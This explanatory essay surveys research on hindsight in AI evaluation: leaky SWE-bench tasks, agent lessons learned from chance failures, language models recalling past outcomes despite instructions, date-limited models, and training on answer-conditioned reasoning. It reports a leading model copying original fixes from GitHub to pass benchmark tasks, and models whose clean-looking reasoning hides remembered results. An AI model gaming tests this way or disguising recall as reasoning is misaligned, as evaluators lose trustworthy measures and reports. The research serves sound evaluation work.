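Users normally file a bug report before anyone fixes the bug, so the report should be a good pre-decision record. SWE-bench, a widely used test of AI programmers, relies on this. It gives an agent a real report from the code-sharing site GitHub and checks the agent's solution with the tests that accompanied the original fix. But some reports contain the solution, and for others someone posts it in the discussion underneath.

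*SWE-Bench+* (2024) reports 18 such cases in SWE-bench Lite and 37 in SWE-bench Verified, two versions of the test. Judging by the paper's percentages, these were among the 54 Lite tasks and 112 Verified tasks that an early agent using GPT-4 had solved. So for about a third of the agent's successes, the solution was already on the page. The agent might have solved some of these tasks anyway, and a solution in the discussion helps only if the tester gives the agent the discussion.

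A report that helps an agent find the fix is a leak only if someone added information to it after seeing the fix. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) found that 31.7% of 199 benchmark reports named a file that needed changing, as did 28.6% of 199 ordinary reports used for comparison. Programmers using an agent at work would give it the same sort of clue.

People wrote detailed instructions for each task in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of all 731 public tasks. In 22 of them, the main defect was that the instructions gave away part of the solution or the tests. One set of instructions specified which block of code to change, and engineers rewrote it to describe only how the program should behave.

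The opposite fault, hindsight in the grading, was much more common. In 141 tasks, the tests required something that the instructions never mentioned, so they penalised reasonable work. For example, an agent following the instructions would produce the name "Sample.app", but one test accepted only "Sample" because the original programmer had removed the ending.

GitHub was a larger source of leaks than the instructions. One leading model had copied the original fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and only 237 of those results held up after the testers blocked GitHub. The 114 lost tasks are about five times the number with leaky instructions.

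The reviewers repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. On the 642 that remain, with outside access blocked, the 11 systems tested solved between 87.2% and 99.4%, and Claude Opus 5 came first. The best systems therefore no longer need a leaked solution in the instructions, although they may remember some fixes from training. SWE-bench Verified is no longer useful for comparing them, because they solve nearly all of it and may have seen its older reports in training.

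### When an agent learns from bad luck

AI agents now write something like post-mortems on their own work. After a run, a model reads what happened and writes a short lesson, which the agent stores and reads before later runs. ReasoningBank, one such method, gives the model separate instructions for successes and failures. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) does too, and its instructions for successes require the model to list the key decisions and point to later events showing that each choice "was necessary for success", which a single successful run can't show.

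Kazuki Nakayashiki measured how luck affects such lessons in *Lessons from Luck*. He created 256 imaginary workplaces, each with a routine task, such as backing up data, and two tools for doing it. A log showed how often each tool had worked over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%, and they cost the same. Nakayashiki then scripted a previous run in which an agent chose one of the tools, and assigned the run a success or a temporary failure regardless of which tool the agent chose.

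A model read the scripted run and wrote a lesson using ReasoningBank's instructions. A fresh session of the same model then received the full log, the result of the previous run and one stored note, and had to say which tool it would use first. The note was either the lesson or a control, such as an irrelevant fact about the workplace. Nakayashiki published the protocol before the main experiment, which produced 90,084 valid answers from 11 models.

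When the better tool had failed by chance, models that read the resulting lesson chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. With an irrelevant note they did so in 0.4%, even though they saw the same log and knew about the same failure. After a success of the better tool, the rates were 0.1% with the lesson from that success and 0.1% with the irrelevant note. The study's main measure subtracts these baselines:

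(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

Nakayashiki reports this as +0.112. The lesson was harmful only when combined with news of the failure. When models read the same lesson after a success, they chose the worse tool in 0.2% of cases.

After a failed backup, for example, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a lesson that advised trying the other tool "in the same run". That is sensible when a second attempt is possible. But in the next session, the agent used the lesson as a reason to start a new run with the worse tool, which had worked 196 times out of 365, compared with 309 for the better one. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5, in another workplace, described a single failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and recommended keeping the better tool. The study doesn't establish how often the lesson was at fault and how often the agent misapplied it in the next session.

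Switching tools after a failure can be rational, because the tool might still be broken. In half the workplaces, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, which ruled this out. The effect there was +0.042, and choosing the worse tool was clearly a mistake. In the other half, the log didn't include any statement about whether failures were independent, and the effect was +0.181. About four fifths of the overall effect therefore came from cases where a cautious reader had some excuse for switching. The excuse is only partial, because models given the irrelevant note had the same information about the failure and almost never switched. But the models were told only that their notes came from earlier runs, so they might have treated a lesson as drawing on more experience than the log showed.

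Lucky successes had almost no effect. When the worse tool had happened to work, models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the resulting lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note, and the main measure was +0.002. ReasoningBank's instructions may explain the asymmetry, since after a failure they require the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which encourages a change even when nothing was wrong. The scripts may also have contributed, because the agent gave a reason only when it chose the better tool.

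The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the conditions behind the main result. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of +0.047 and +0.031. The other six showed larger effects, and Qwen 3.8 Max had the largest, at +0.352. In Yao and colleagues' refund experiments, too, the largest Claude and GPT models were harder to sway than the smallest. But size alone can't explain the pattern here, because Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro aren't their makers' small models.

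Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the writing instructions. The first added a note asking the model to judge whether the decision was sound given only what the agent knew before the outcome, which lowered the overall rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second replaced the separate instructions with one set for both outcomes and told the model to say so if nothing needed to change. That lowered the rate to 3.1%. The table shows how often the six most affected models chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

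| Model | Original instructions | Added note on judging the decision | One set of instructions | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

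Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The second both dropped the separate instructions and allowed the model to leave everything as it was, so either or both could explain the improvement.

The experiment tested one lesson, read once, in an artificial choice between two tools. Real agents accumulate many lessons, which might correct one another or repeat the same mistake. They also rarely have a reliable log of hundreds of earlier runs to check a lesson against, so bad luck could mislead them more often than it did here. Nakayashiki also didn't test a note that recorded the failure without giving advice, so part of the effect may come from mentioning the failure twice.

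The success of the two rewritten instructions is also hard to interpret, because none of the failures in the study came from a broken tool, so a model that ignored every failure would have got a perfect score. Before adopting either change, a developer would need to repeat the test with some broken tools and check that the agent still learned to avoid them.

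## Language models that already know how past events turned out

If a model read the result of a case during pretraining, even a clean input such as the waiter's claim form tests its memory as well as its judgment. The problem is worse for famous cases such as the crash near Cali, because a large model has probably read many accounts of it, most of them explaining what the crew should have done.

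Hindsight can affect a model's judgment of a case even if the model has never read about that case. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, give the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might call the article's tone optimistic, while one that has read about the 2008 financial crisis might call it negative. The later information comes from the model's training rather than the article, so it can affect how the model reads anything from that year.

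One suggested test for whether a model's knowledge of the outcome could affect a task is to ask whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. Knowing the outcome usually doesn't affect copying a name or a figure out of a document, but it can affect judgments about whether a fact was relevant or a risk was serious. Grading a decision consists largely of such judgments.

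### Why the answers can't separate skill from recall

Lopez-Lira and colleagues state the problem formally. Let Q be a question that uses only information available at time t, θ the model's actual parameters, and θₜ the parameters it would have had if the same training had used only text from before t. A tester wants f(Q; θₜ) but can only observe f(Q; θ). If the observed answer is right, the model may be a good forecaster, or it may be a poor one that has memorized the result. Both would give the same answer, so the model's forecasting ability is what economists call *non-identified*, meaning that the data would look the same whatever its true value.

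A wrong answer is no more informative than a right one about whether a model remembers the outcome, because a model told to ignore the future might be imitating a worse forecaster. A model fine-tuned to forget may only have learned to hide what it remembers. A test that finds no memory doesn't rule it out, since a different prompt might reveal it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore treat any memory they detect as a lower bound on what the model remembers.

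They had GPT-4o forecast quarterly growth in US GDP, told it to ignore everything after 2010, and checked whether each forecast fell on the right side of 2.5%. It did so 97.6% of the time for quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of the time for quarters from then until October 2023, when the model's training text ended. For quarters after that, it did so only 40% of the time. At most eight such quarters had passed, so the 40% is imprecise, but a forecaster with 98% accuracy would be very unlikely to do that badly.

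Removing names did not reliably prevent recall. Researchers removed every name, number, place and date from the transcript of a call with investors, but GPT-4o still identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, the quarter and the year. It also recognised every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. A model is less likely to recognise a waiter's dispute in Dunblane, which has had far less coverage. But even when a model can't name a case, it may still draw on training data about how similar cases ended.

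Models may still have skill, but a tester can't measure it from answers about the past without making further assumptions or comparing different models and dates.

### Asking for the outcome and nothing else

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure recall by removing everything a model could reason from. They give it a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Since a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, they can read off the three probabilities directly. They call their measure *lookahead propensity*:

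LAP = P(up) + P(down)

A value near 1 means the model gives a direction, and a value near 0 means it answers "unknown". The prompt contains no news, so any direction the model gives has to come from training.

The model was Llama 3.3 70B, whose training text ends in December 2023. Kodak's shares rose by as much as 318% on 29 July 2020, the day after it announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients. Given only the company and that date, the model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Across 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, LAP was at least 0.95 for roughly 23% of company-days, and the model assigned almost all the probability to "unknown" for 42%. For 2024, after the cutoff, none of the 7,806 queries had a LAP above 0.0001.

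The model might have answered "unknown" for 2024 only because the date was beyond its training, and guessed for earlier dates. Gao and colleagues therefore checked whether its recall was right. Each one-unit increase in P(up) − P(down) went with a return 0.26 percentage points higher. This relationship held where LAP was high and disappeared where it was low, as expected if the model remembered some real outcomes.

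Remembering an outcome is harmless if it doesn't affect the forecast. To test whether it did, the researchers gave the model the headlines and had it rate each as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. They then estimated how well the ratings predicted the next day's return, in percentage points:

return = 0.141 × rating + 0.162 × rating × LAP + other terms

A one-step better rating was associated with a return 0.14 points higher when the model recalled nothing, and 0.30 points higher when LAP was 1. A one-standard-deviation rise in LAP strengthened the ratings' effect by about 32% of its average size. The increase was about 12% in a similar test in which the model predicted companies' investment from their calls with investors.

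The method assumes that headlines would predict returns equally well on remembered and forgotten days if memory played no part. This is doubtful because the days a model remembers tend to be dramatic ones, when the news probably mattered more to the price. Gao and colleagues controlled for the model's confidence in its rating and the result held, but confidence doesn't measure how important the news was. They also report that the link between LAP and accuracy was no longer significant after the cutoff. This adds little evidence because LAP was almost exactly zero on every day in 2024, leaving no variation to test.

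Even if the assumption holds, the test can show only that memory affected the forecasts, not by how much. Comparing accuracy before and after the cutoff could have misled a tester into concluding that memory gave no advantage, because the ratings' average effect was 0.21 points in the years covered by the model's training data and 0.44 in 2024.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events can replace real ignorance. The researchers gave nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these, 201 had been settled before every model's training cutoff and 276 after every cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 and compared Brier scores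 on the two sets.

The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the sets overall, but 91% on business questions and only 33% on politics and geopolitics. The researchers suspect that knowledge of heavily covered events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

Some gap might remain even if the models followed their instructions perfectly. From January 2023, the older questions were at most about 15 months away, while the newer ones were at least two years away and so harder to predict. Human forecasters scored about the same on both sets (0.232 and 0.243), but they made their predictions within two weeks of each question opening, so their scores don't show whether a gap would remain for predictions made from January 2023.

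Comparing two models on identical questions gives more convincing evidence. DeepSeek-V3.2's training text covered most or all of the last quarter of 2024, while GPT-5.1's ended in September. On questions settled in that quarter, DeepSeek's Brier score was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204 (lower is better). On questions whose outcomes could not have been in either model's training text, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. DeepSeek's advantage on the earlier questions most likely came from memorized outcomes, although only two models were compared.

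Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed most of the problem. When they followed the cutoff instruction and reasoned step by step, about 98% of their explanations made no explicit reference to later information, yet the gap remained. The three models trained specifically to reason made such references slightly less often than the other six, but their gap was larger (0.097 versus 0.067), possibly just because they remember more.

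The leak was obvious when Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, answered 100% and cited parliamentary votes, which was information it wasn't supposed to have. It was harder to detect when a Gemini model put the chance of a lasting ceasefire in Ukraine by January 2024 at 4%, on the grounds that such ceasefires are historically rare. A careful forecaster with no hindsight could have written the same thing, so a reader can't tell whether the model was making a forecast or rationalizing a remembered result.

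A model can also overcorrect. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, asked older models to predict share prices a year ahead, and counted a prediction as leaked if it came within 3% of the real price. They first checked that the model could recall the price when asked directly. Telling GPT-4o not to use later information cut its leakage from 86.6% to 7.2%. But the average gap between its predictions and human analysts' rose from about $72 to $491, so it was avoiding the remembered price by giving implausible ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced its leakage to a similar level without moving much further from the analysts. An evaluator that overcorrected as GPT-4o did might excuse a decision that was plainly bad at the time.

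### Training a model to respect a cutoff date

Training works much better than instructions at stopping a model from stating later facts. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model, GPT-5.4, a question, a cutoff date and a possible answer, and had it explain whether the answer used anything from after that date. For example, if the question was how to describe Twitter in May 2015, the teacher should flag any mention of Elon Musk buying the company. The researchers then trained two Qwen 2.5 models to write such critiques, and tested how those models answered questions themselves.

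One test asked models for the exact date of an event that was still in the future at the cutoff, so they should have declined to answer. The table shows how often each model gave the correct date anyway, averaged over cutoffs 1, 14 and 30 days before the event.

| Model | No extra training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.8% | 35.5% | 0.8% |
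| Qwen 2.5 14B | 69.8% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.3% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.5% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.0% | – | – |

The larger commercial models leaked most when the cutoff was close to the event. GPT-5.4 gave the date in 49.6% of cases with a cutoff one day before the event, but in only 7.2% with a cutoff 30 days before. This is a problem for evaluating medical decisions, because their results often follow within hours or days.

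Training helped less when the models had to write several facts about a topic as it stood in an earlier year. For the 7B model, the share of facts from after the cutoff fell from 21.8% to 14.0%. Critiques that checked only whether the facts were true did not help in this way, so the dates in the critiques seem to matter.

These tests count later facts that appear in the answer. But an evaluator often gives only a grade, and remembering the result can make that grade too harsh even if the answer states no later facts. Ding and colleagues did not test for this, and did not include law or finance. Their training also leaves the later knowledge in the model. Li and colleagues found a large gap even though the explanations were already 98% clean, so this training may mainly remove the visible signs of hindsight.

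### Models that stop at a given year

A model can't recall an outcome that wasn't in its training data. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, using only web pages collected by each model's cutoff. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

Teaching these models to follow instructions could have given them knowledge of later events, because the usual training examples come from people or models that have that knowledge. The researchers had a recent model turn each year's documents into questions and answers, then used a program to reject any pair containing words that were neither in the document nor on a list of common connecting words. The filter keeps out new facts, but recent models still chose which documents and facts to use, so some hindsight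 could remain in the selection, as it does in a judge's choice of facts.

To measure the value of hindsight, Yan and colleagues had the models rate 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024. The clean rating of each headline came from the model that stopped the year before. The biased rating came from the 2024 model, which had read about the later years. They then estimated:

return = a × clean rating + b × (biased rating − clean rating) + other terms

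The reported lookahead premium of 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) is b multiplied by one standard deviation of the difference between the ratings. It measures how much higher the next day's return tended to be when the biased model was more favourable than the clean one by one standard deviation, not how much hindsight improved the overall forecasts. Used alone, the clean ratings had an effect of 28.3 basis points per standard deviation and the biased ratings 33.0, a difference of only 4.7.

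The premium isn't purely hindsight either. Rearranging the equation gives (a − b) × clean rating + b × biased rating, so b is the weight on the second model's rating when both are available. Two clean models that made different mistakes could also both get positive weights, because combining two ratings is usually more accurate than using one. Yan and colleagues argue that better training data in later years is unlikely to explain the result, but this wouldn't rule out the benefit of combining ratings. Repeating the calculation with two clean models would show how large that benefit is.

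Using a date-limited model means giving up a lot of capability. The 2024 DatedGPT model scored 23.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge with four options per question, which is about what guessing would give. DatedGPT performs similarly to other models of its size and can classify headlines, but it can't be expected to assess a negligence claim. Gao and colleagues mention a larger date-limited series with 4 billion parameters, which is still far smaller than the models developers use as evaluators.

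*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar series, ChronoGPT-Instruct, with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. None of the models correctly named a president or completed a sentence about a major event from after its cutoff. But an automatic judge preferred their answers only 12.6% to 16.8% of the time over those of Qwen 1.5 1.8B, a model of similar size trained on about 31 times as much text.

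The researchers also used the models' ratings of headlines to choose shares, and compared the resulting Sharpe ratios, which divide average return by its variability. ChronoGPT scored 0.95, against 1.53 for the Qwen model and 1.76 for Llama 3.2 3B, both of which were trained on text about much of the test period. Yet Llama 3.2 1B, whose training text also covered much of that period, scored only 0.38. Training on such text was not enough to make a weak model good at the task, so hindsight can't explain the whole gap between ChronoGPT and the better models.

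He and colleagues also found that their 2024 model wasn't the best in every earlier year, and concluded that lookahead bias was modest. That may be true of their series, but those models are small and trained on little text, so they memorize less. The finding is weak evidence about a model like GPT-4o, which can recall economic figures.

### Separating hindsight from a better model

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work at an investment firm, tried to find out whether current models rate news about healthcare companies well because they understand it or because their training text covered what happened to the companies. In *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings*, they used an old model to separate these explanations. Four models rated the same 62,492 daily news summaries. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4-mini had training text running into 2025. The other two were FinBERT,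 an older model for financial text, and a version of GPT-2 (first released in 2019) that the researchers fine-tuned on examples from before 2020.

A current model may beat GPT-2 because it is better, but if hindsight accounts for part of its lead, the lead should shrink for companies whose results came after its training cutoff. The researchers measured each model by the correlation between its ranking of the companies and their later returns. The table shows each model's lead over GPT-2 in predicting twelve-month returns. For FinBERT, the researchers used Claude's cutoff date.

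| Model compared with GPT-2 | Lead before the cutoff | Lead after the cutoff | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.020 | −0.002 | −0.022 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.042 | +0.011 | −0.031 |
| FinBERT | +0.015 | −0.055 | −0.070 |

The two current models' leads over GPT-2 shrank after the cutoff, as they would if hindsight had helped them before it. But FinBERT's lead over GPT-2 shrank by more than either, although neither FinBERT nor GPT-2 could have known the results. Some other change around that time, perhaps in the market or the kind of news, must have favored GPT-2. The result also depends on which old model is used for comparison, since Claude's lead over FinBERT grew after the cutoff, from 0.005 to 0.053. For returns over one and three months, the current models had almost no lead over GPT-2 even before the cutoff.

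Also, only 10 to 15 overlapping months counted as after the cutoff, and most of the twelve-month periods in them had started before it. GPT-5.4-mini had written the summaries, so even GPT-2's input might have contained hindsight. Fu and colleagues conclude that they can't say whether hindsight helped with twelve-month returns.

Their other experiment avoids the difference in quality by comparing a model with itself. GPT-5.4-mini forecast how 300 companies would rank, once with names and dates hidden and once with them visible. Both times, it was instructed to use no outside knowledge. At twelve months, seeing the names and dates improved the correlation by 0.025 before the cutoff and 0.008 after it. At three months, the improvements were 0.013 and 0.001. Only the three-month difference was statistically clear.

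This looks like recall despite the instruction. A company's name also gives the model access to legitimate background, such as the company's earlier drug trials, and a model has less recent background for dates after its cutoff. That could explain some of the difference, but the design is still better than comparing models that differ in size, age and training.

### Grading past decisions with an AI evaluator

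The safest decisions to grade are those whose results came after the evaluator's training cutoff. The tribunal heard the waiter's claim in April 2026, so the result can't appear in training text that ended in 2025, but it may appear in the training text of later models. A developer who wants blind grades should therefore collect them early and store them, or keep a copy of an open-weight model that predates the results, since companies can withdraw the models they host. The developer also needs a good number of such cases, because Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that a small sample from after the cutoff isn't enough to distinguish skill from undetected memory.

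For older decisions, a developer can adapt Gao and colleagues' query. For example, the developer could give the evaluator only the parties' names and the year, and ask it who won, with "claimant", "employer" and "unknown" as the possible answers. Adding some invented cases would show how often it guesses. If it confidently names the right winner in a real case, that case is a poor test of its judgment. If it answers "unknown", that is only weak evidence that it doesn't know the outcome. The developer can also have it grade the same file with and without names and dates, and look more closely if the grades differ greatly.

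Neither check detects general knowledge that became available after the decision. Suppose an evaluator is grading a doctor's decision in 2015 to prescribe a drug that regulators withdrew in 2019. The evaluator may have read nothing about the patient, and hiding the doctor's name would not change its grade, but it has learned that the drug is dangerous. A model trained only on text from 2015 or earlier would not have learned this, but existing models of that kind are too weak to grade the decision. The developer could require the evaluator to support every criticism with a source from 2015 or earlier, and a person could check that it does. That would catch a criticism based on the withdrawal, but not a tendency to give too much weight to the few early warnings that turned out to be right.

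## Training on reasoning written with the answer in view

Tests of model memory show how knowing an outcome can affect a judgment, but not what a model learns from text whose writers knew the outcome. To study this, researchers can fine-tune one copy of a model on reasoning written with the answer visible and another on reasoning written without it, then test both on new problems without giving them the answers. The clearest experiments use mathematics, where worked solutions are plentiful and a program can check the final answer.

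### A hint that disappears before training

Answer-conditioned traces began as a practical way to teach a model to reason without paying people to write thousands of worked examples. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, attempt each problem step by step. They fine-tuned the original model on the attempts that ended in the right answer, then repeated the cycle with the improved model.

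This loop stalls because problems the model never solves don't enter the training data. So for each failed problem, the researchers marked the right answer in the question and asked for the reasoning again, a step they called "rationalization". Before training, they deleted the hint, so the text looked as though the model had reached the answer unaided. In their notation, an ordinary attempt is a sample from p(r|x), the model's distribution over reasoning r given the problem x. A hinted attempt is a sample from p(r|x,y), where y is the answer, which the model doesn't have in use.

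Training on hinted reasoning did not visibly reduce accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option everyday questions, accuracy was 68.8% without hinted reasoning and 72.5% with it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it rose from 10.1% to 10.7%, a difference of about eight questions out of 1,319, and the hinted version also had ten more rounds of training. But hinted reasoning covered only 8.5% of the CommonsenseQA training problems and 0.5% of the GSM8K ones. The STaR results are therefore little evidence of how a model would perform if all its training text came from writers who knew the answer, as court judgments do.

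Checking the final answer also lets some bad reasoning through. A guess on a five-option question is right 20% of the time, and some of the reasoning that passed the filter was empty. In one common pattern, the model wrote that the answer must have a certain property, then asserted without argument that its chosen option had it. Zelikman and colleagues warned that yes-or-no decisions would produce many poor rationales, and they had no solution. A tribunal claim is close to a yes-or-no decision because the claimant either wins or loses. If the model is also given the result, almost every attempt will end at the right answer, and the filter will remove almost nothing.

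### A teacher that has read the solution

In *self-distillation*, one model is both teacher and student. The teacher receives privileged information, such as a worked solution, and the student receives only the problem. In the main version, *on-policy* self-distillation, the student learns from its own attempts. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) counts more than two hundred works on this version.

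The student first writes an attempt. The teacher writes nothing. At each position in the attempt, it gives its own probabilities for the next token, having read the solution and the student's text so far. The training program then adjusts the student to reduce the gap between the two sets of probabilities, usually measured as

D = Σ p_T(v) log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token v. Suppose that after a doubtful step the student gives "wait" a probability of 30% and "so" 70%. The teacher knows where the solution is heading and gives them 5% and 95%. Then D is about 0.20, and training makes "wait" less likely at that point. The student never reads the solution, but it learns to write like someone who has.

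The appeal of this method is its efficiency. Robert and Qader report that in the founding study it matched or beat reinforcement learning on mathematics using one response of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, compared with eight responses of up to 16,000 tokens for reinforcement learning. But each training step takes about twice as long, so the saving in computation is smaller than those figures suggest.

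### What seeing the solution does to doubt

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, investigated why self-distillation often made models worse at mathematics. They chose 100 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, solved in one to four of eight attempts. They varied what the model could see and counted how often it used ten words that express uncertainty, including "wait", "maybe", "perhaps" and "check".

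| What the model saw besides the problem | Score | Length (tokens) | Uncertainty words | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Final write-up of a solution | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution, including the thinking behind it | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that most of the fall from 182.5 to 8.8 comes from responses becoming seven times shorter. Uncertainty words also became about three times rarer within the remaining text. The final write-up alone raised the score to 0.78 but left nearly all the expressed uncertainty in place. That uncertainty largely disappeared only when the model could follow a complete line of thought.

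Kim and colleagues describe how rich this context is with the difference H(y\*|x) − H(y\*|x,c), where y\* is an ideal correct response and c is the extra material. This difference has the same form as hindsight content, but here c removes the uncertainty of a solver who has not yet worked out the answer.

To see whether the change in style mattered, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct responses written without the solution and another copy on 800 written with it. They tested both copies on new problems, without solutions. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, and MATH500 is a broader set of problems.

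| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| 800 responses written without the solution | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| 800 responses written with the solution | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Every response in both sets ended in the right answer, so wrong answers can't explain the collapse. This is the nearest thing to a direct demonstration that training on text written with hindsight can damage a model that must work without it, but it doesn't show that rationalization caused the damage. The responses written with the solution averaged about 2,000 tokens and the others about 12,000, so the damaged model may have just learned to stop early. Training another model on short correct responses written without the solution would have separated the effect of brevity from that of hindsight.

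Another experiment gives more direct evidence about the cause because it leaves hindsight out. Kim and colleagues trained the model by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that makes a response more likely when its answer is right. GRPO assigns each token an *advantage* A, which is positive if training should make the token more likely. The researchers replaced A with min(A, −0.5) wherever the model had written one of the ten uncertainty words, so that training always discouraged those words, even in correct responses. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, as in self-distillation, but by less.

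So discouraging doubt is harmful in itself and probably accounts for part of the damage from seeing solutions. The researchers suggest that the drop may be smaller because the ten words don't include other ways of expressing doubt, such as "I'm not sure". Self-distillation may also do harm in other ways. Length remains a complication here too, since the penalty shortened the responses.

Asking the teacher to sound unsure did not solve the problem. When told to include as much uncertainty as possible while looking at the solution, the teacher used 31.4 uncertainty words instead of 8.8, still far below 182.5. Its students did slightly better but still lost much of their accuracy. Ordinary self-distillation also changed the student's predictions as well as its wording. The average entropy of its next-token predictions fell from 0.378 to 0.248, which means the student had become more certain.

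The damage depends on how varied the tasks are. Earlier studies had found that self-distillation improved accuracy in chemistry and programming, but Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry questions came from six types and that the programming set used the same 131 problems for training and testing. In their own experiments with up to 128 mathematics problems, self-distillation quickly raised scores on the training problems while making responses up to eight times shorter. The same student models got worse at unfamiliar competition problems, and those trained on the fewest problems lost the most. A developer who tested only on familiar types of problem would have seen an improvement, just as testing on ordinary held-out records did not reveal the fault in the classifier that relied on "failed to prove".

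### Telling a model not to reveal the answer

An obvious remedy is to show the model the answer but tell it to keep the answer out of its reasoning. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tested this on everyday requests that people had sent to chatbots. The "answer" was a whole reference response, and the model had to write reasoning that could have led to it. They used three measures of how much the reasoning depended on the answer.

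*Lexical anchoring* is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning. Words already in the question don't count, and rare words count more.

*Trajectory anchoring* measures how much easier the reasoning is to predict, token by token, for a model that can see the answer. With Q for the question, A for the answer and R for the reasoning so far, it is the average over all positions of

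H(next token | Q, R) − H(next token | Q, A, R)

*Probabilistic anchoring* measures how much the finished reasoning helps a model predict the answer. If a model needs 2 bits per token to encode the answer from the question alone, and 1.2 bits after reading the reasoning, the reasoning has reduced the bits needed by 40% and the score is 0.4. Sound reasoning also makes its conclusion more predictable, so a high score isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers therefore compared each method with reasoning written without the answer, at the low end, and the answer itself pasted in as reasoning, at the high end.

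| Instruction to the model | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that leads to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Same, but don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Same, with a stronger warning | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer removed a few telltale words but increased the answer's influence on the text as the model wrote it. Peng and colleagues compare this to the finding that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more. To avoid revealing the answer, a model has to keep track of it, and that can affect every sentence. They did not test this explanation by looking inside the model, and the increase was only about five points on their scale. Still, a developer who checked the traces only for leaked words would have concluded that the instruction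 worked.

Their own method has the model first write a skeleton, which gives it something to follow besides the answer. The skeleton is a list of steps labelled with tags such as "plan", "inference", "evaluation" or "backtrack". Each step has a short description without results, for example "calculate the ratio" where the full reasoning would give the value 0.5. The model then writes the complete reasoning from the skeleton. The answer stays visible throughout, so this reduces the model's dependence on it but doesn't remove it. Some models left out tags or included results in the skeleton, so the researchers also fine-tuned a teacher to produce the format reliably.

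They trained several models on 100,000 of these traces. On ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 after training on plain answer-conditioned traces, 56.3 with skeletons and 59.5 with skeletons from the fine-tuned teacher. All the trained versions did badly on competition mathematics. The untrained model scored 70.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 33.3% after training on plain answer-conditioned traces and 44.2% with the best skeleton version.

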